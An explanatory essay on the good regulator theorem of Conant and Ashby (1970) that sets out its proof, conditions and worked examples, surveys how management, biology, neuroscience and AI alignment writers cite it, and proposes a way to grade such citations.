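# How the good regulator theorem has been cited in management cybernetics, biology, neuroscience and AI alignment

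## The theorem and why its title is quoted so widely

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), a nine-page paper in the *International Journal of Systems Science*. A regulator is the part that acts to keep outcomes steady, such as a thermostat or an airport control tower. Conant and Ashby proved that if a regulator makes outcomes as predictable as the situation allows and never randomises between actions, its action is a function of the state of the system it acts on, meaning that each state goes with exactly one action.

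The title is broader than the theorem because it covers every good regulator and uses the word "model", which most readers take to mean much more than a function. The title is also the part people quote, and authors in management, biology, neuroscience and AI have cited it for the claim that firms, cells, brains and machines must have models of their surroundings. Whether the paper supports a particular claim of this kind depends on details that the title omits.

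### Two cyberneticians and their question

Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist whose interest in the brain led him to the theory of machines. From 1930 to 1959 he worked mostly as a clinical psychiatrist and research pathologist and developed his theoretical ideas in his spare time, according to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*. In 1946 he noted in his journal an idea for an "isomorphism making machine". By March 1948 he had turned it into the homeostat, an electromechanical device that readjusted itself after a disturbance until it was stable again. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) he set out his law of requisite variety, which is roughly that a regulator can hold outcomes steady against many different disturbances only if it has enough different responses. He moved to the University of Illinois at the start of the 1960s and retired in 1970, the year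 the paper appeared.

Conant worked in information engineering at the same university's Chicago campus. Peter Asaro's *Bibliography* (1999) of Ashby's work lists an earlier joint report by Conant and Ashby, from 1967, on information and redundancy in regulatory systems. Conant also edited a volume of Ashby's papers in 1981.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener named cybernetics in 1948. The field flourished from the Second World War through the 1960s. It did not survive as a unified academic field, according to the University of Illinois Distributed Museum's *Heinz von Foerster*, but it helped start cognitive science, robotics, artificial intelligence and others. The theorem came out near the end of cybernetics' best years, which is probably part of why its later readers are spread across so many fields.

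Ashby's base at Illinois was the Biological Computer Laboratory, which Heinz von Foerster opened in 1958. Müller (2000) recounts in *A Brief History of the BCL* that the laboratory's main backers were the US Air Force and Navy, which then had very large budgets for non-military basic research. An Air Force grant also supported the 1970 paper. The laboratory's research programme for 1969 ranged from logic and linguistics to the brain of the tiger salamander. In a laboratory this broad, it was normal to look for laws that would hold for any regulator, whether made of nerve cells or wire.

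By then people were building models of many systems they hoped to control. Conant and Ashby mention the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flows of money among banks. The model-builders thought a model might help, but a sponsor could always object that some other method was better and the model a waste of time. Conant and Ashby asked whether making a model is one option among several or a necessary part of regulation.

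Conant and Ashby had two audiences in mind. The first was the designer of, say, an airport traffic system, whom the theorem would reassure that modelling the system was not useless. The second was the student of the brain. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its environment, but so far as Conant and Ashby knew, they had offered this only as a possibility. A proof would make it a requirement, and experimenters could then look for the models. Conant and Ashby hoped this would provide "the basis for a theoretical neurology". This second hope explains much of the paper's later influence, because the proof would establish a fact about brains without anyone having to examine one.

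### The hunter and the pheasant

To make the question exact, Conant and Ashby borrowed a scheme from G. Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and illustrated it with a hunter shooting at a flying pheasant. The disturbances are the things that vary from shot to shot and tend to spoil the result: the angle of the bird, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The system is everything in the dynamics of bird and gun outside the hunter's brain. The regulator is in the hunter's brain, and its action is what happens there. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Hits are the good outcomes, and the hunter is a good regulator if the shot hits whatever the disturbance.

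Conant and Ashby also distinguished regulators that respond to the cause of an error from those that respond only after the error has occurred. In their example, one centre in a cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its skin senses the cold at once, the nervous system reacts early, and the blood temperature rises without falling first. A regulator that responds only to errors can never remove them all. Conant and Ashby therefore considered error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and wrote with the other kind in mind, although they held that the theorem applies to both. The distinction matters for later uses of the paper because many familiar regulators, including the household thermostat, work from errors.

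"Good" still needs a measure. One could ask whether every outcome falls in the good set, or, where outcomes are numbers, whether they stay close to a target. Conant and Ashby chose a third measure, entropy, because it also works where one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. Outcome entropy is a number for how unpredictable the outcome is, in bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, a fair coin toss has one bit, and four equally likely outcomes have two. In general

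H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z and the sum runs over all outcomes. The theorem counts regulation as best when this number is as low as it can go.

Suppose that the pheasant comes from the left, the centre or the right equally often, that the hunter can aim at any of the three, and that the only outcomes are a hit and a miss. A hunter who always aims at the bird hits every time, and the outcome entropy is zero. A hunter who always aims at the centre hits one time in three, and the entropy is about 0.92 bits. A hunter who always aims at the wrong place never hits, and the entropy is zero again. By the theorem's measure the third hunter regulates as well as the first, because entropy measures how consistent the outcomes are, not whether anybody wants them.

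### Functions, isomorphisms and homomorphisms

In the theorem, a regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each state of the system. A function is the special case that assigns exactly one action to each state. A hunter who always aims left at birds from the left, and does the same for other directions, follows a function. So does a hunter who always aims at the centre, since a function may assign the same action to several or all states. A hunter who tosses a coin to choose between two aims whenever a bird comes from the left does not follow a function. The proof shows that a regulator can reach the lowest possible outcome entropy without choosing any actions at random.

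Conant and Ashby discussed at length what the word "model" could mean and whether it could cover a function. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which anyone would call a model. They then considered a model of Switzerland with the heights exaggerated, a subway map on which only the connections are right, and eventually relations that only a mathematician would recognise. They found no natural boundary between models and non-models.

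Mathematics has two stricter terms. An isomorphism pairs the parts of two things one to one and preserves the relations among the parts. A homomorphism also preserves the relations, but several parts of the original may share one counterpart in the copy. For example, a 24-hour clock face with Roman numerals is isomorphic to a 24-hour face with ordinary ones. A 12-hour face is only a homomorphic copy, because 3:00 and 15:00 fall on the same mark. Adding hours still works, since four hours after 15:00 is 19:00 and four hours after 3 is 7, the mark for 19:00, but the 12-hour face doesn't show which half of the day it is. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe a homomorphic model as roughly a coarse-grained version of the original.

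Conant and Ashby used the word "isomorphic" in their abstract, but the theorem itself involves only a mapping from the system's states to the regulator's actions, and that mapping can be many to one. They conceded that "isomorphism" and "model" have so many definitions that it might seem possible to make "practically any assertion one likes", including their own title, true by adjusting the definitions. They still believed they had found one case worth stating.

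### From theorem to slogan

By late 2024 the paper had more than 1,700 citations. In management cybernetics, which Stafford Beer founded on Ashby's ideas, writers apply the theorem to managers and the firms they run. Systems biologists cite it in work on how cells adapt to their surroundings, and neuroscientists cite it in work on movement and attention. Virgo and colleagues write that the idea continued in control theory as the internal model principle, a separate 1976 result about what a controller must contain to cancel a class of disturbances robustly. They also see the theorem's influence in writing on the free-energy principle, which holds that organisms perceive and act to keep a measure of surprise low. The theorem puzzles artificial life researchers because they have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

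The Santa Fe Institute's press included the paper in *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*, where James Crutchfield's introduction to it, *Requisite Complexity*, places it in a tradition that today's complex-systems research revives. In machine learning, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) says that the paper's spirit has inspired many people but that the theorem is of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. Some AI alignment researchers cite the paper when they argue that a competent AI system must contain a world model, meaning information from which one could predict the effects of the system's actions.

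Authors can misstate what a source says when they work from its abstract or someone else's summary, or when they remember its title but forget the conditions on its result. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations, meaning any claims credited to a source. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were wrong (95 percent confidence interval 14.1 to 20.0). In 8.0 percent the error was major, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. The error rate had not improved since the 1980s, and a journal's prestige was a poor guide to its accuracy.

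Baethge and Jergas's figure of 16.9 percent shows that a reference in a published article does not guarantee that the source supports the claim, but it should not be used to estimate how many of the 1,700 citations are wrong. The figure is for medicine, the studies behind it differ so widely that the prediction interval for a new one runs from 5 to 46 percent, and Baethge and Jergas excluded studies of how authors quote a single paper.

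Baethge and Jergas advise authors to read what they cite and not to quote from abstracts. This helps with the 1970 paper too, but readers can still be misled, because Conant and Ashby state their conclusion more strongly than their proof allows. They warn in the introduction that "some qualifications are essential", but on the last page they declare that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment, and that "it must". The qualifications are in the middle of the paper, among set notation and terms like "reguland" and "coenetic variable", while the title is a plain English sentence that is easy to remember. Virgo and colleagues judge that the paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms" in showing what the title claims, because the theorem allows for regulators that are not models and are just as good, though more complicated than necessary.

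The title is a slogan that people quote as if it were the theorem, and its wording has changed in use. *Law of Regulatory Models*, an entry in the online reference work Principia Cybernetica Web, misdates the paper to 1982 and gives the claim as every good regulator "must be (contain) a model". Adding "contain" changes the claim. For a regulator to be a model in Conant and Ashby's sense, its actions only have to correspond to the states of the system. For it to contain one, something inside it has to carry information about the system, and the proof does not deal with the insides of regulators.

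*From Maps to Metabolism* (November 2026) gives the theorem as "must contain a model", without the brackets. It attacks the use of the theorem to support machine consciousness, arguing that a thermostat regulates temperature and no one concludes that it is conscious. But it grants "entirely" that regulation requires an internal model, a claim Conant and Ashby did not prove.

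## What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a table of outcomes and a rule for picking actions. Conant and Ashby state that the "simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" produces events "related to the events S by a mapping" h from S to R. The reguland is the system, the events S are its states, and the events R are the regulator's actions. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome entropy H(Z) as low as possible. An optimal regulator is simplest, as the proof makes clear, if it also picks its actions without randomness.

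In modern notation, the ingredients are a finite set of states with probabilities p(s), a finite set of actions, and an outcome table ψ with one outcome z = ψ(r, s) for every pair of action r and state s. The designer of the regulator cannot change any of these. Only the regulator's rule is free, which means p(r|s), the probability of action r when the system is in state s. Any such rule fixes the probability of each outcome,

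p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s), where the sum runs over all pairs with ψ(r, s) = z,

and so it also fixes H(Z). The theorem is that at least one of the rules with the lowest H(Z) is a function h from states to actions, so that p(r|s) is 1 when r = h(s) and 0 otherwise. The simplest of the lowest-entropy rules all have this form.

### An example with three states

Suppose that the system has three states, the regulator has two actions, and there are two outcomes:

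| State | Probability | Outcome of action a | Outcome of action b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1/2 | good | bad |
| s2 | 1/4 | bad | good |
| s3 | 1/4 | good | good |

The rule "a in s1, b in s2, a in s3" always gives the good outcome, so its outcome entropy is zero, the minimum. A regulator that always takes action a gets the bad outcome in s2, so its outcomes split three to one and the entropy is ¾ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂ 4, or 0.811 bits. Always taking action b splits the outcomes evenly, which raises the entropy to one bit.

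Suppose that the regulator follows the first rule in s1 and s2 but tosses a coin to choose between a and b in s3. Both actions give the good outcome there, so the entropy is still zero and the regulator is still optimal. But its action is no longer a function of the state, because it can take either action in s3. Replacing the coin with a fixed action gives either a, b, a or a, b, b for s1, s2 and s3 respectively. Both are simplest optimal regulators, so there can be more than one.

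Under a, b, a the regulator does the same thing in s1 and s3, so its actions distinguish s2 from the other two states but not s1 from s3. The action carries about 0.81 of the state's 1.5 bits of entropy. Under a, b, b the regulator does the same thing in s2 and s3 instead, and its action carries exactly one bit. The two regulators are equal by the theorem's criterion, although their actions reveal different amounts about the system. Neither is isomorphic to the system in the one-to-one sense that the paper's abstract suggests, and no regulator could be, because there are three states and only two actions.

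### The proof

The main step of the proof is a lemma: under an optimal rule, all actions with nonzero probability in a given state lead to the same outcome in that state.

Conant and Ashby prove by contradiction that an optimal rule never takes actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose an optimal rule sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂ in one state, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂, with z₁ at least as probable overall as z₂. Taking r₁ slightly more often and r₂ slightly less often in that state raises the probability of z₁ by some amount Δ, lowers that of z₂ by Δ, and leaves every other outcome's probability unchanged. Making two probabilities more unequal in this way always lowers the entropy, so the original rule was not optimal.

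Conant and Ashby take this property of entropy as known. It follows from one line of calculus:

dH/dΔ = log₂ [(p(z₂) − Δ) / (p(z₁) + Δ)].

For any Δ above zero, the fraction is less than one, so its logarithm is negative and the entropy falls as Δ grows. In the example, a regulator that acts correctly in s2 and s3 but tosses a fair coin to choose its action in s1 gets the bad outcome a quarter of the time, and the entropy is 0.811 bits. If it chooses action a in s1 three quarters of the time, it gets the bad outcome an eighth of the time, and the entropy falls to 0.544 bits. If it always chooses a in s1, the entropy is zero.

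The last step removes any remaining randomness. By the lemma, an optimal rule can randomise in a state only between actions that have the same outcome there. Choosing any one of those actions with probability one therefore leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged. Doing this for every state produces a rule that assigns a single action to each state, which is the function h.

Conant and Ashby call this rule the simplest "in an obvious sense". Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, writes this sense as the condition that H(R|S), the uncertainty about the action once one knows the state, is at its minimum. Thobani doubts that a designer would call this simple, since a regulator without noise may take more work to build than one with some. The condition also doesn't penalise complicated functions. A rule with a different action for each of a thousand states counts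 as just as simple as a rule with one action for all of them, if both are optimal.

### What the proof assumes

The proof relies on the following conditions, some of which appear only partway through it:

- The states have fixed probabilities, and the regulator's actions do not affect them.
- The state and the action together settle the outcome, with no further element of chance.
- The regulator's action can depend directly on the state, and every rule of the form p(r|s) is available.
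- Success means the lowest possible outcome entropy. A regulator that comes close does not count.
- All optimal rules produce the same outcome probabilities.
- Among equally successful regulators, only those without leftover randomness are simplest.

The fifth condition is unnecessary. Conant and Ashby adopted it because, they said, other cases would complicate the argument without really affecting it. Harwood (2025) proves a broader version without it in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. The hunter who always hits and the one who always misses are both optimal but have opposite outcomes, so they break the condition. The lemma still holds for both hunters, because it only compares an optimal rule with a slightly altered copy of itself.

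One can try to satisfy the second condition by counting any source of chance as part of the system's state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that this works only if the regulator may have imperfect information about the state, which the original proof doesn't allow. For example, if a gust of wind might push the shot off course, the gust becomes part of the state, and the third condition then requires that the hunter's action be free to depend on it.

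This makes the third condition the most restrictive in practice. Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator receives only the first five. The theorem does not apply to such a regulator, or to most engineered and biological regulators, because sensors rarely pick up everything that matters.

The proof also leaves out time and considers only one state, one action and one outcome. Conant and Ashby do mention earlier in the paper that the variables may include past values, so a regulator with memory fits if one defines the sets suitably. Commenters on Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) disputed how widely this applies. Harwood's main example was a thermostat, with the outside temperature as the system's state. One commenter, Richard Kennaway, objected that an ordinary thermostat measures the room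 temperature, which is the outcome, and has no access to the outside temperature. By his argument, the theorem excludes every controller that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one can divide time into steps and treat each temperature as the result of the step before. Kennaway did not accept this, because a room and its thermostat affect each other continuously.

A thermostat fails the theorem's conditions, although Conant and Ashby intended the theorem to cover error-controlled regulators and dividing time into steps produces an arrangement of roughly the right shape. The next temperature depends on the weather and the windows, which the thermostat has no information about. A thermostat that switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one also has no single action for the temperatures in between, unless the state includes whether the heater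 is already on.

### The paper's four comments on the theorem

Conant and Ashby concede, in the first of four comments after the proof, that other regulators may be just as successful as the simplest one while being "unnecessarily complex", and that these are not models of their systems. The coin-tosser in s3 is one of them. "Every" in the title is therefore wrong by the paper's own account, unless "good" means "optimal and free of needless randomness". Thobani makes the same point about the logic: if a good regulator exists, then some good regulator is a function of the state, which is a weaker claim than that all of them are.

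Second, anyone designing the best regulator need only search the functions from states to actions. In the three-state example there are infinitely many rules, since each probability can take any value from zero to one, but only eight functions, two of which are optimal. This is probably the theorem's most useful consequence for an engineer who can observe the state, although the number of functions grows quickly and reaches ten billion with ten states and ten actions.

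In their third comment, Conant and Ashby observe that their proof doesn't depend on specifying the inputs to the regulator or the system, so it covers both of their wiring diagrams. In error control, the disturbance reaches the regulator through the system, and the regulator's actions are a mapped version of the system's states. In cause control, the disturbance reaches the regulator and the system separately. Conant and Ashby call the modelling "stronger" in cause control because the regulator and the system receive the same input and a mapping connects their outputs, which makes one a homomorphism or isomorphism of the other.

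Earlier in the paper, Conant and Ashby list different definitions of homomorphism, and they say that the relation in their theorem is essentially the "Black Box" one, which compares inputs and outputs and ignores internal states. Their list also includes a more demanding definition for machines, from Hartmanis and Stearns (1966), in which the inputs, outputs and internal states of one machine must all correspond to those of the other, and each machine must move from state to state in step with its counterpart. A regulator that met this definition would come close to what most readers understand by a working model, but the theorem doesn't use it.

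In their fourth comment, Conant and Ashby relax the requirement of fixed probabilities. If the probabilities of the states drift slowly, the theorem holds for any period in which they are nearly constant, and the best function h changes with them. Conant and Ashby describe this as a time-varying model of a time-varying system.

A variation on the example shows how the function can change and reveals a peculiarity of the entropy measure. Suppose that s1 always ends well and s2 always ends badly, whatever the regulator does, and that the regulator can determine the outcome only in s3. Entropy is lowest when the regulator produces in s3 whichever outcome is already more common. With the original probabilities, this is the good outcome. If s1 and s2 swap probabilities but the system otherwise works the same way, the bad outcome becomes more common, and the optimal regulator produces it in s3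 too. This gives an entropy of 0.811 bits, whereas producing the good outcome in s3 would give 1 bit.

### Baez's and Wentworth's criticisms

The mathematician John Baez got stuck when he tried to read the paper in 2016. He complained on his blog that Conant and Ashby use basic notation in nonstandard ways and do not state clearly what the theorem assumes and concludes, and he ended up working from his own guess at its core. Conant and Ashby do use the same letter, in italic and in roman type, for the regulator as an object and for the set of events in it, and they give most of their assumptions after the theorem, inside the proof. Virgo and colleagues credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing earlier that the theorem covers only some good regulators. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) reports that critics find the paper too loose about what counts as a model or as good regulation,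 and doubt that its proof establishes the claim in its title.

Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, found the argument easier to follow but criticized its presentation more harshly, writing that the paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen on a work of mathematics. He writes that making a model usually means reconstructing a system's variables, parameters or structure from some information about them. In that sense, the claim that good regulation requires making a model is false.

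One of Wentworth's objections is that the proof gives the regulator the state it is supposed to model. Conant and Ashby begin with a regulator that gets its information from the disturbances, directly or indirectly, and has to deal with their effects on the system. In the proof, the regulator's rule is p(r|s), which takes the state itself as input. Conant and Ashby do not remark that this changes the problem by removing any need to infer the state from indirect evidence, which the original regulator might have had to do.

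His other objection is that the notion of a model is too weak. The regulator of a very complicated system could be the identity function, which only returns whatever it receives, as a wire does. If that happened to give the lowest entropy, the regulator would still count as a model of the system.

Thobani describes a case at the opposite extreme. A golfer can putt at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees toward a hole whose location varies, and the ground always slopes so that the ball goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator, and its constant angle counts as a function of the hole's location but carries no information about it. Together, the two cases show that a regulator can meet the paper's standard by copying everything about the system or by ignoring it completely.

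Some readers also find the result too slight to argue over. The blog post *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a response to Wentworth, treats such theorems as simple corollaries of a more general fact about probabilities, and a reply, apparently by Wentworth, "totally" endorses that view of the original theorem. A short proof can still be worth having, but people have tried to base too much on this one.

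### What can be said in the paper's defence

The theorem is true, and it does not need the one condition that looks arbitrary. Conant and Ashby were fairly open about what they had shown. They say that they will measure success by entropy, and they explain that they call a regulator a "model" if applying a mapping h to what the system does gives what the regulator does. The proof and the comments after it give readers most of what they need to see the limits of the title's claim. The abstract and the closing remarks, including those about the brain, are harder to defend.

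There is also a reasonable case for the entropy measure. If the set of good outcomes is narrow, keeping outcomes within it usually makes them highly predictable, so low entropy is often necessary for good regulation, though never sufficient. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have seen confining the outcome to a narrow range as the hard part, and the location of that range as more a matter of choice. This fits a thermostat with a dial, because once the device can hold a temperature, the user can easily change the target. It fits the variation above less well, because that regulator has no dial and can reach the lowest entropy only by producing the bad outcome more often.

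Wentworth partly defends the theorem on the point about information. If the regulator receives some other input X instead of the state, and X contains enough information to determine the state exactly, the proof still works almost unchanged. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby probably intended this. The conclusion also becomes more interesting. A hunter can't observe the pheasant's position directly, only the light that reaches the eye, and countless different patterns of light can come from a bird approaching from the left. Under the repaired theorem, the simplest optimal hunter responds the same way to every pattern that goes with the same state. This hunter behaves exactly like one who first works out the state from the light and then acts on the state alone.

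Harwood extends this to regulators whose input does not fully determine the system's state. In his version, a regulator with the lowest outcome entropy and no needless randomness takes the same action after any two inputs that imply the same probabilities for the system's states. Wentworth had shown something similar for regulators that maximise expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes, but was unsure whether it would hold for entropy. The best action for each input can be found separately when maximising expected utility, but when minimising entropy it may depend on what happens after the other inputs, as it did in s3 when s1 and s2 swapped probabilities. Harwood's proof avoids this problem with an argument close to the original lemma, and it also allows chance to affect the outcome.

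Harwood stresses that the repaired versions still describe only behaviour. They relate a regulator's inputs to its outputs and require nothing of its internal structure except that it can produce that behaviour. A hunter with a huge lookup table, listing an aim for every pattern of light, would satisfy the repaired theorem without representing where the bird is. Ruling out the lookup table requires further assumptions, such as a penalty for storing information, which Wentworth adds in a theorem of his own.

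## How to grade a claim that cites the theorem

People usually cite Conant and Ashby to support a specific statement, such as that a firm needs a model of its market. To grade the statement, a reader identifies its claim about the regulator, compares the case with the theorem's conditions, and checks the direction of the inference and what the model is supposed to represent. The reader then gives one of four verdicts.

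### Four readings of "model"

The first step is to write the claim as a sentence that names a regulator and a system and states how they are related. The claim will then fit one of four readings, which the table lists from weakest to strongest, using Conant and Ashby's hunter as the example.

| Reading | What the claim says | What it means for the hunter |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The regulator's action is a function of the system's state | The hunter always aims the same way at a bird in the same place |
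| As-if | The regulator behaves as though it first worked out the system's state and then acted on it | The hunter responds alike to every pattern of light that a bird in one place can produce |
| Internal-state | Something inside the regulator carries information about the system | An experimenter could read the bird's position from the hunter's brain |
| Working-model | The regulator's insides reproduce how the system changes, and one could use them to predict it | When the bird flies behind a tree, the hunter's brain tracks where it will come out |

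The published proof supports only the function reading. The as-if reading, which describes only the regulator's behaviour, also requires that the regulator's input determine the system's state. A commenter on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* mentions robots that estimate their position from how far their wheels have turned. If the wheels never slip and the robot starts from a known place, the record of wheel travel determines its position, and the simplest optimal robot acts as though it had first worked out where it is. If the wheels can slip, the same record fits several positions and the as-if reading no longer follows.

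The internal-state reading doesn't follow from the function reading, because a function can be constant, like the angle of the fixed putter. A weak version does follow if no constant action achieves the lowest possible outcome entropy. The best actions then vary with the state, so whatever links the regulator's input to its action must carry some information about the state. But a plain wire can carry that information, whereas authors who cite the theorem in support of "representations" usually mean something the regulator stores and consults.

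Conant and Ashby themselves used the phrase "working model" for a model that runs in real time. Their example was a flow of electrons that reproduces the flow of underground water in Arizona. The theorem doesn't require a regulator to be anything like this. Harwood's most generous interpretation is that being a function of the state is necessary but not sufficient for modelling in the normal sense.

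The verb in a claim often shows which reading the author intends. "Acts as if" indicates the as-if reading, "contains" and "encodes" indicate the internal-state reading, and "simulates" indicates the working-model reading. "Is a model of" could mean any of the four, so its meaning has to be judged from how the author uses the claim. If the author goes on to look for the model in neurons or computer code, the argument requires one of the stronger readings.

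### Whether the case is in scope

The theorem covers optimal regulators, and its conclusion can fail for a regulator that is only adequate. In the three-state example, the regulator that took the right action in s1 three quarters of the time got the good outcome seven times in eight, but its action was not a function of the state. A species' survival or a firm's profits are evidence only of adequacy. To show optimality, an author would have to state the lowest possible outcome entropy and show that the regulator achieves it.

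It also matters what the regulator is optimal at, since the hunter who always misses is optimal by the theorem's measure. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* proposed redefining the outcome so that worse results come with more coin flips attached, which would make pursuing value the same as pursuing low entropy. The commenter later agreed that the 1970 proof does not work with this construction. The coin flips add chance to the outcome, and the proof assumes there is none.

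"Simplest" is also easy to misread. *Connecting the Good Regulator Theorem with Semantics*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, says that a good regulator "is" a model because it includes nothing extraneous. The proof rules out needless randomness in the regulator's actions, not extraneous parts. A regulator with a thousand idle components would still count as simplest if it reached the lowest entropy and its actions were a fixed function of the state.

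Most real cases probably fail the condition that the regulator sees the state, and the theorem then doesn't show whether the regulator is good. One commenter on Harwood's explanation applied the theorem to the European Union as a regulator of AI development. The commenter noted that the EU cannot have perfect knowledge of what AI developers are doing, and suggested that it will therefore tend to fall short of being a "good" regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense. This doesn't follow, because "optimal" means the best that the available rules allow.

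Finally, the probabilities of the states must stay constant or drift slowly. After a sudden change, a regulator may still be using a rule that was best for the old conditions. A regulator that is still learning is also not yet optimal, so the theorem can describe it only after it has finished learning, if at all.

A claim that fails one of these checks may still be true, but the theorem is then no evidence for it.

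### Direction and object

Authors sometimes cite the theorem as showing that a model gives good regulation, which is a different claim from saying that regulation needs a model. The three-state example refutes it, because all eight functions from states to actions are models by the paper's standard, but six regulate worse than the other two.

The same is true of models in the internal-state sense. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) describes two controllers that sense a random bit, store it and act on it, with some chance of error at each stage. The first takes the corrective action and the second does the opposite. Reversing the action doesn't change how much information passes through the controller, so the two score the same on every information measure in the paper. Without errors, the first always succeeds and the second always fails.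 If each stage has a 10 percent chance of error, each passes on about 0.53 bits in both controllers, but the first controller succeeds about 76 percent of the time and the second about 24 percent.

What is being modelled needs the same care. In the theorem, the model is of the system that the regulator acts on. When a cow's nervous system keeps its blood warm, that system is mostly the cow's own body (its muscles, liver and blood), and the cold air is a disturbance. An author who concludes that the cow has a model of its environment could include the weather in the system, but would have to say so and check the conditions again for the larger system. The theorem doesn't support claims about a model of oneself, because the regulator is not part of the system it regulates. An author would first have to divide the self into a part that regulates and a part that it acts on.

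Sometimes the system being regulated changes partway through an argument. According to another comment on Wentworth's post, Frith and Metzinger cited the theorem in an argument about punishment. A person who tries to avoid punishment is trying to regulate society's behaviour, and so needs an internal model of society's preferences. This model then becomes something like a separate agent that regulates the person, which would explain why people punish themselves. The regulated system is society in the first half of the argument and the person in the second. The commenter found the argument plausible but doubted that the theorem's mathematics had much to do with it, which seems right.

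### The four verdicts

- Matches the theorem: the claim uses the function reading and states the conditions, or it uses the as-if reading and also says that the regulator's input determines the state.
- Matches with a condition left out: the claim would match if the author added a missing condition, such as "simplest", and nothing suggests that the case fails it.
- Needs a different result: the claim goes beyond the theorem, but another theorem or an experiment supports it and the author should cite that.
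- Unsupported: neither the theorem nor any other known result supports the claim as worded. Claims with a known counterexample belong here.

Which of the last two grades a claim gets depends on what researchers have proved since 1970, so one that was unsupported when its author made it may now need only a different citation.

### Grading the 1970 paper

The standard for grading other claims is the theorem together with the conditions in its proof. Just below the theorem, Conant and Ashby restate it "somewhat less rigorously" as a claim about "the best regulator". This restatement matches the theorem except that it leaves out the condition that the regulator be the "simplest".

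The title gets the same verdict under the paper's definition of a model as a mapping, because it too omits "simplest". But a reader who sees only the title has no reason to accept that definition. If "model" means something one could run to predict what the system will do next, the title is unsupported, and the fixed putter is a counterexample. Many disagreements about the theorem probably arise because people are grading different readings of the title.

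The abstract sets stricter conditions, correctly limiting the claim to regulators that are "maximally both successful and simple", but its conclusions are looser. It says such a regulator must be isomorphic with its system, which is unsupported in the usual one-to-one sense, as the three-state example shows. Conant and Ashby then add, "Making a model is thus necessary." But the theorem compares only finished rules, regardless of how anyone arrives at them, so a regulator that got the right function by luck would satisfy it without anyone having made a model.

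The abstract also includes the corollary that the brain must learn by forming models of its environment, to the extent that it is to regulate successfully and efficiently enough to survive. That condition does limit the claim. But the theorem doesn't cover learning, and applying it to the environment rather than the body takes further argument. The corollary needs a different result, and later theorems about agents that must handle many tasks come closer to providing one.

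In the closing discussion, Conant and Ashby write that any regulator must model what it regulates "if it conforms to the qualifications given". In the next sentence they say there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment, and that "it must". This follows only if the brain meets those qualifications, which means that it reaches the lowest possible entropy without needless randomness and with full access to the state. They offer no evidence that it meets any of them, so their conclusion about the brain is unsupported.

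The passage also weakens its own argument. Conant and Ashby compare the brain to the heart. People once assumed that whatever the heart did was right, but engineers now know what a pump should do and can measure how well the heart does it. Conant and Ashby propose measuring how efficiently the brain models in the same way. But such a standard is only useful if the brain might fall short of it, and a brain that fell short would not be an optimal regulator, so the theorem would not apply to it.

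### "Contain or have access to"

Wikipedia's entry on the theorem gives the title, followed by a fairly careful paraphrase: a regulator that is maximally simple among optimal regulators must behave as an image of the system under a homomorphism. The next sentence begins "More accurately" and says that every good regulator must "contain or have access to" a model of the system.

This claim is unsupported, and it is less accurate than the sentence it corrects. It drops "optimal" and "simple" and changes "behave as" to "contain", which makes it a claim about the regulator's internal state rather than its behaviour. The theorem doesn't support "have access to" either. That wording seems to weaken the claim by allowing for a regulator that consults a model, as a pilot consults a chart, but in the proof the regulator sees the state itself and has no need to consult a model of it. The fixed putter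 is optimal, and it neither contains nor consults a model.

Someone who wants to say that every good regulator has a model can cite Virgo and colleagues, who distinguish having a model from being one. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They define good regulation differently from the original theorem, as staying within a set of acceptable states. The model may be trivial, since the result covers even a doorstop, whose "belief" never changes. The observer also chooses the interpretation, which need not correspond to any particular part inside the regulator.

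*Good Regulator Theorems*, a two-sentence wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, is a better short summary. It says that the theorem "supposedly proves" the title and that this description has some problems.

### Common signs of a bad citation

A citation deserves a closer look if the author quotes only the title, leaves out "simplest", or changes "be" to "contain". The last change is common. In the comments on Harwood's explanation, for example, a reader quotes the theorem as "Every good regulator of a system must contain a model of that system."

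The meaning of "good" also tends to change when the theorem is cited. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) applies the theorem to any system or organism "capable of adaptive control", which must "have, or embody" a model of its environment. Many organisms can adapt without being optimal at anything. The paper adds that models lie on a continuum, with the nematode worm *C. elegans* at the simple end, and that the worm's internal model mostly prescribes fixed transitions between ways of moving. Such a broad notion of a model makes the claim easier to accept but less informative about the worm.

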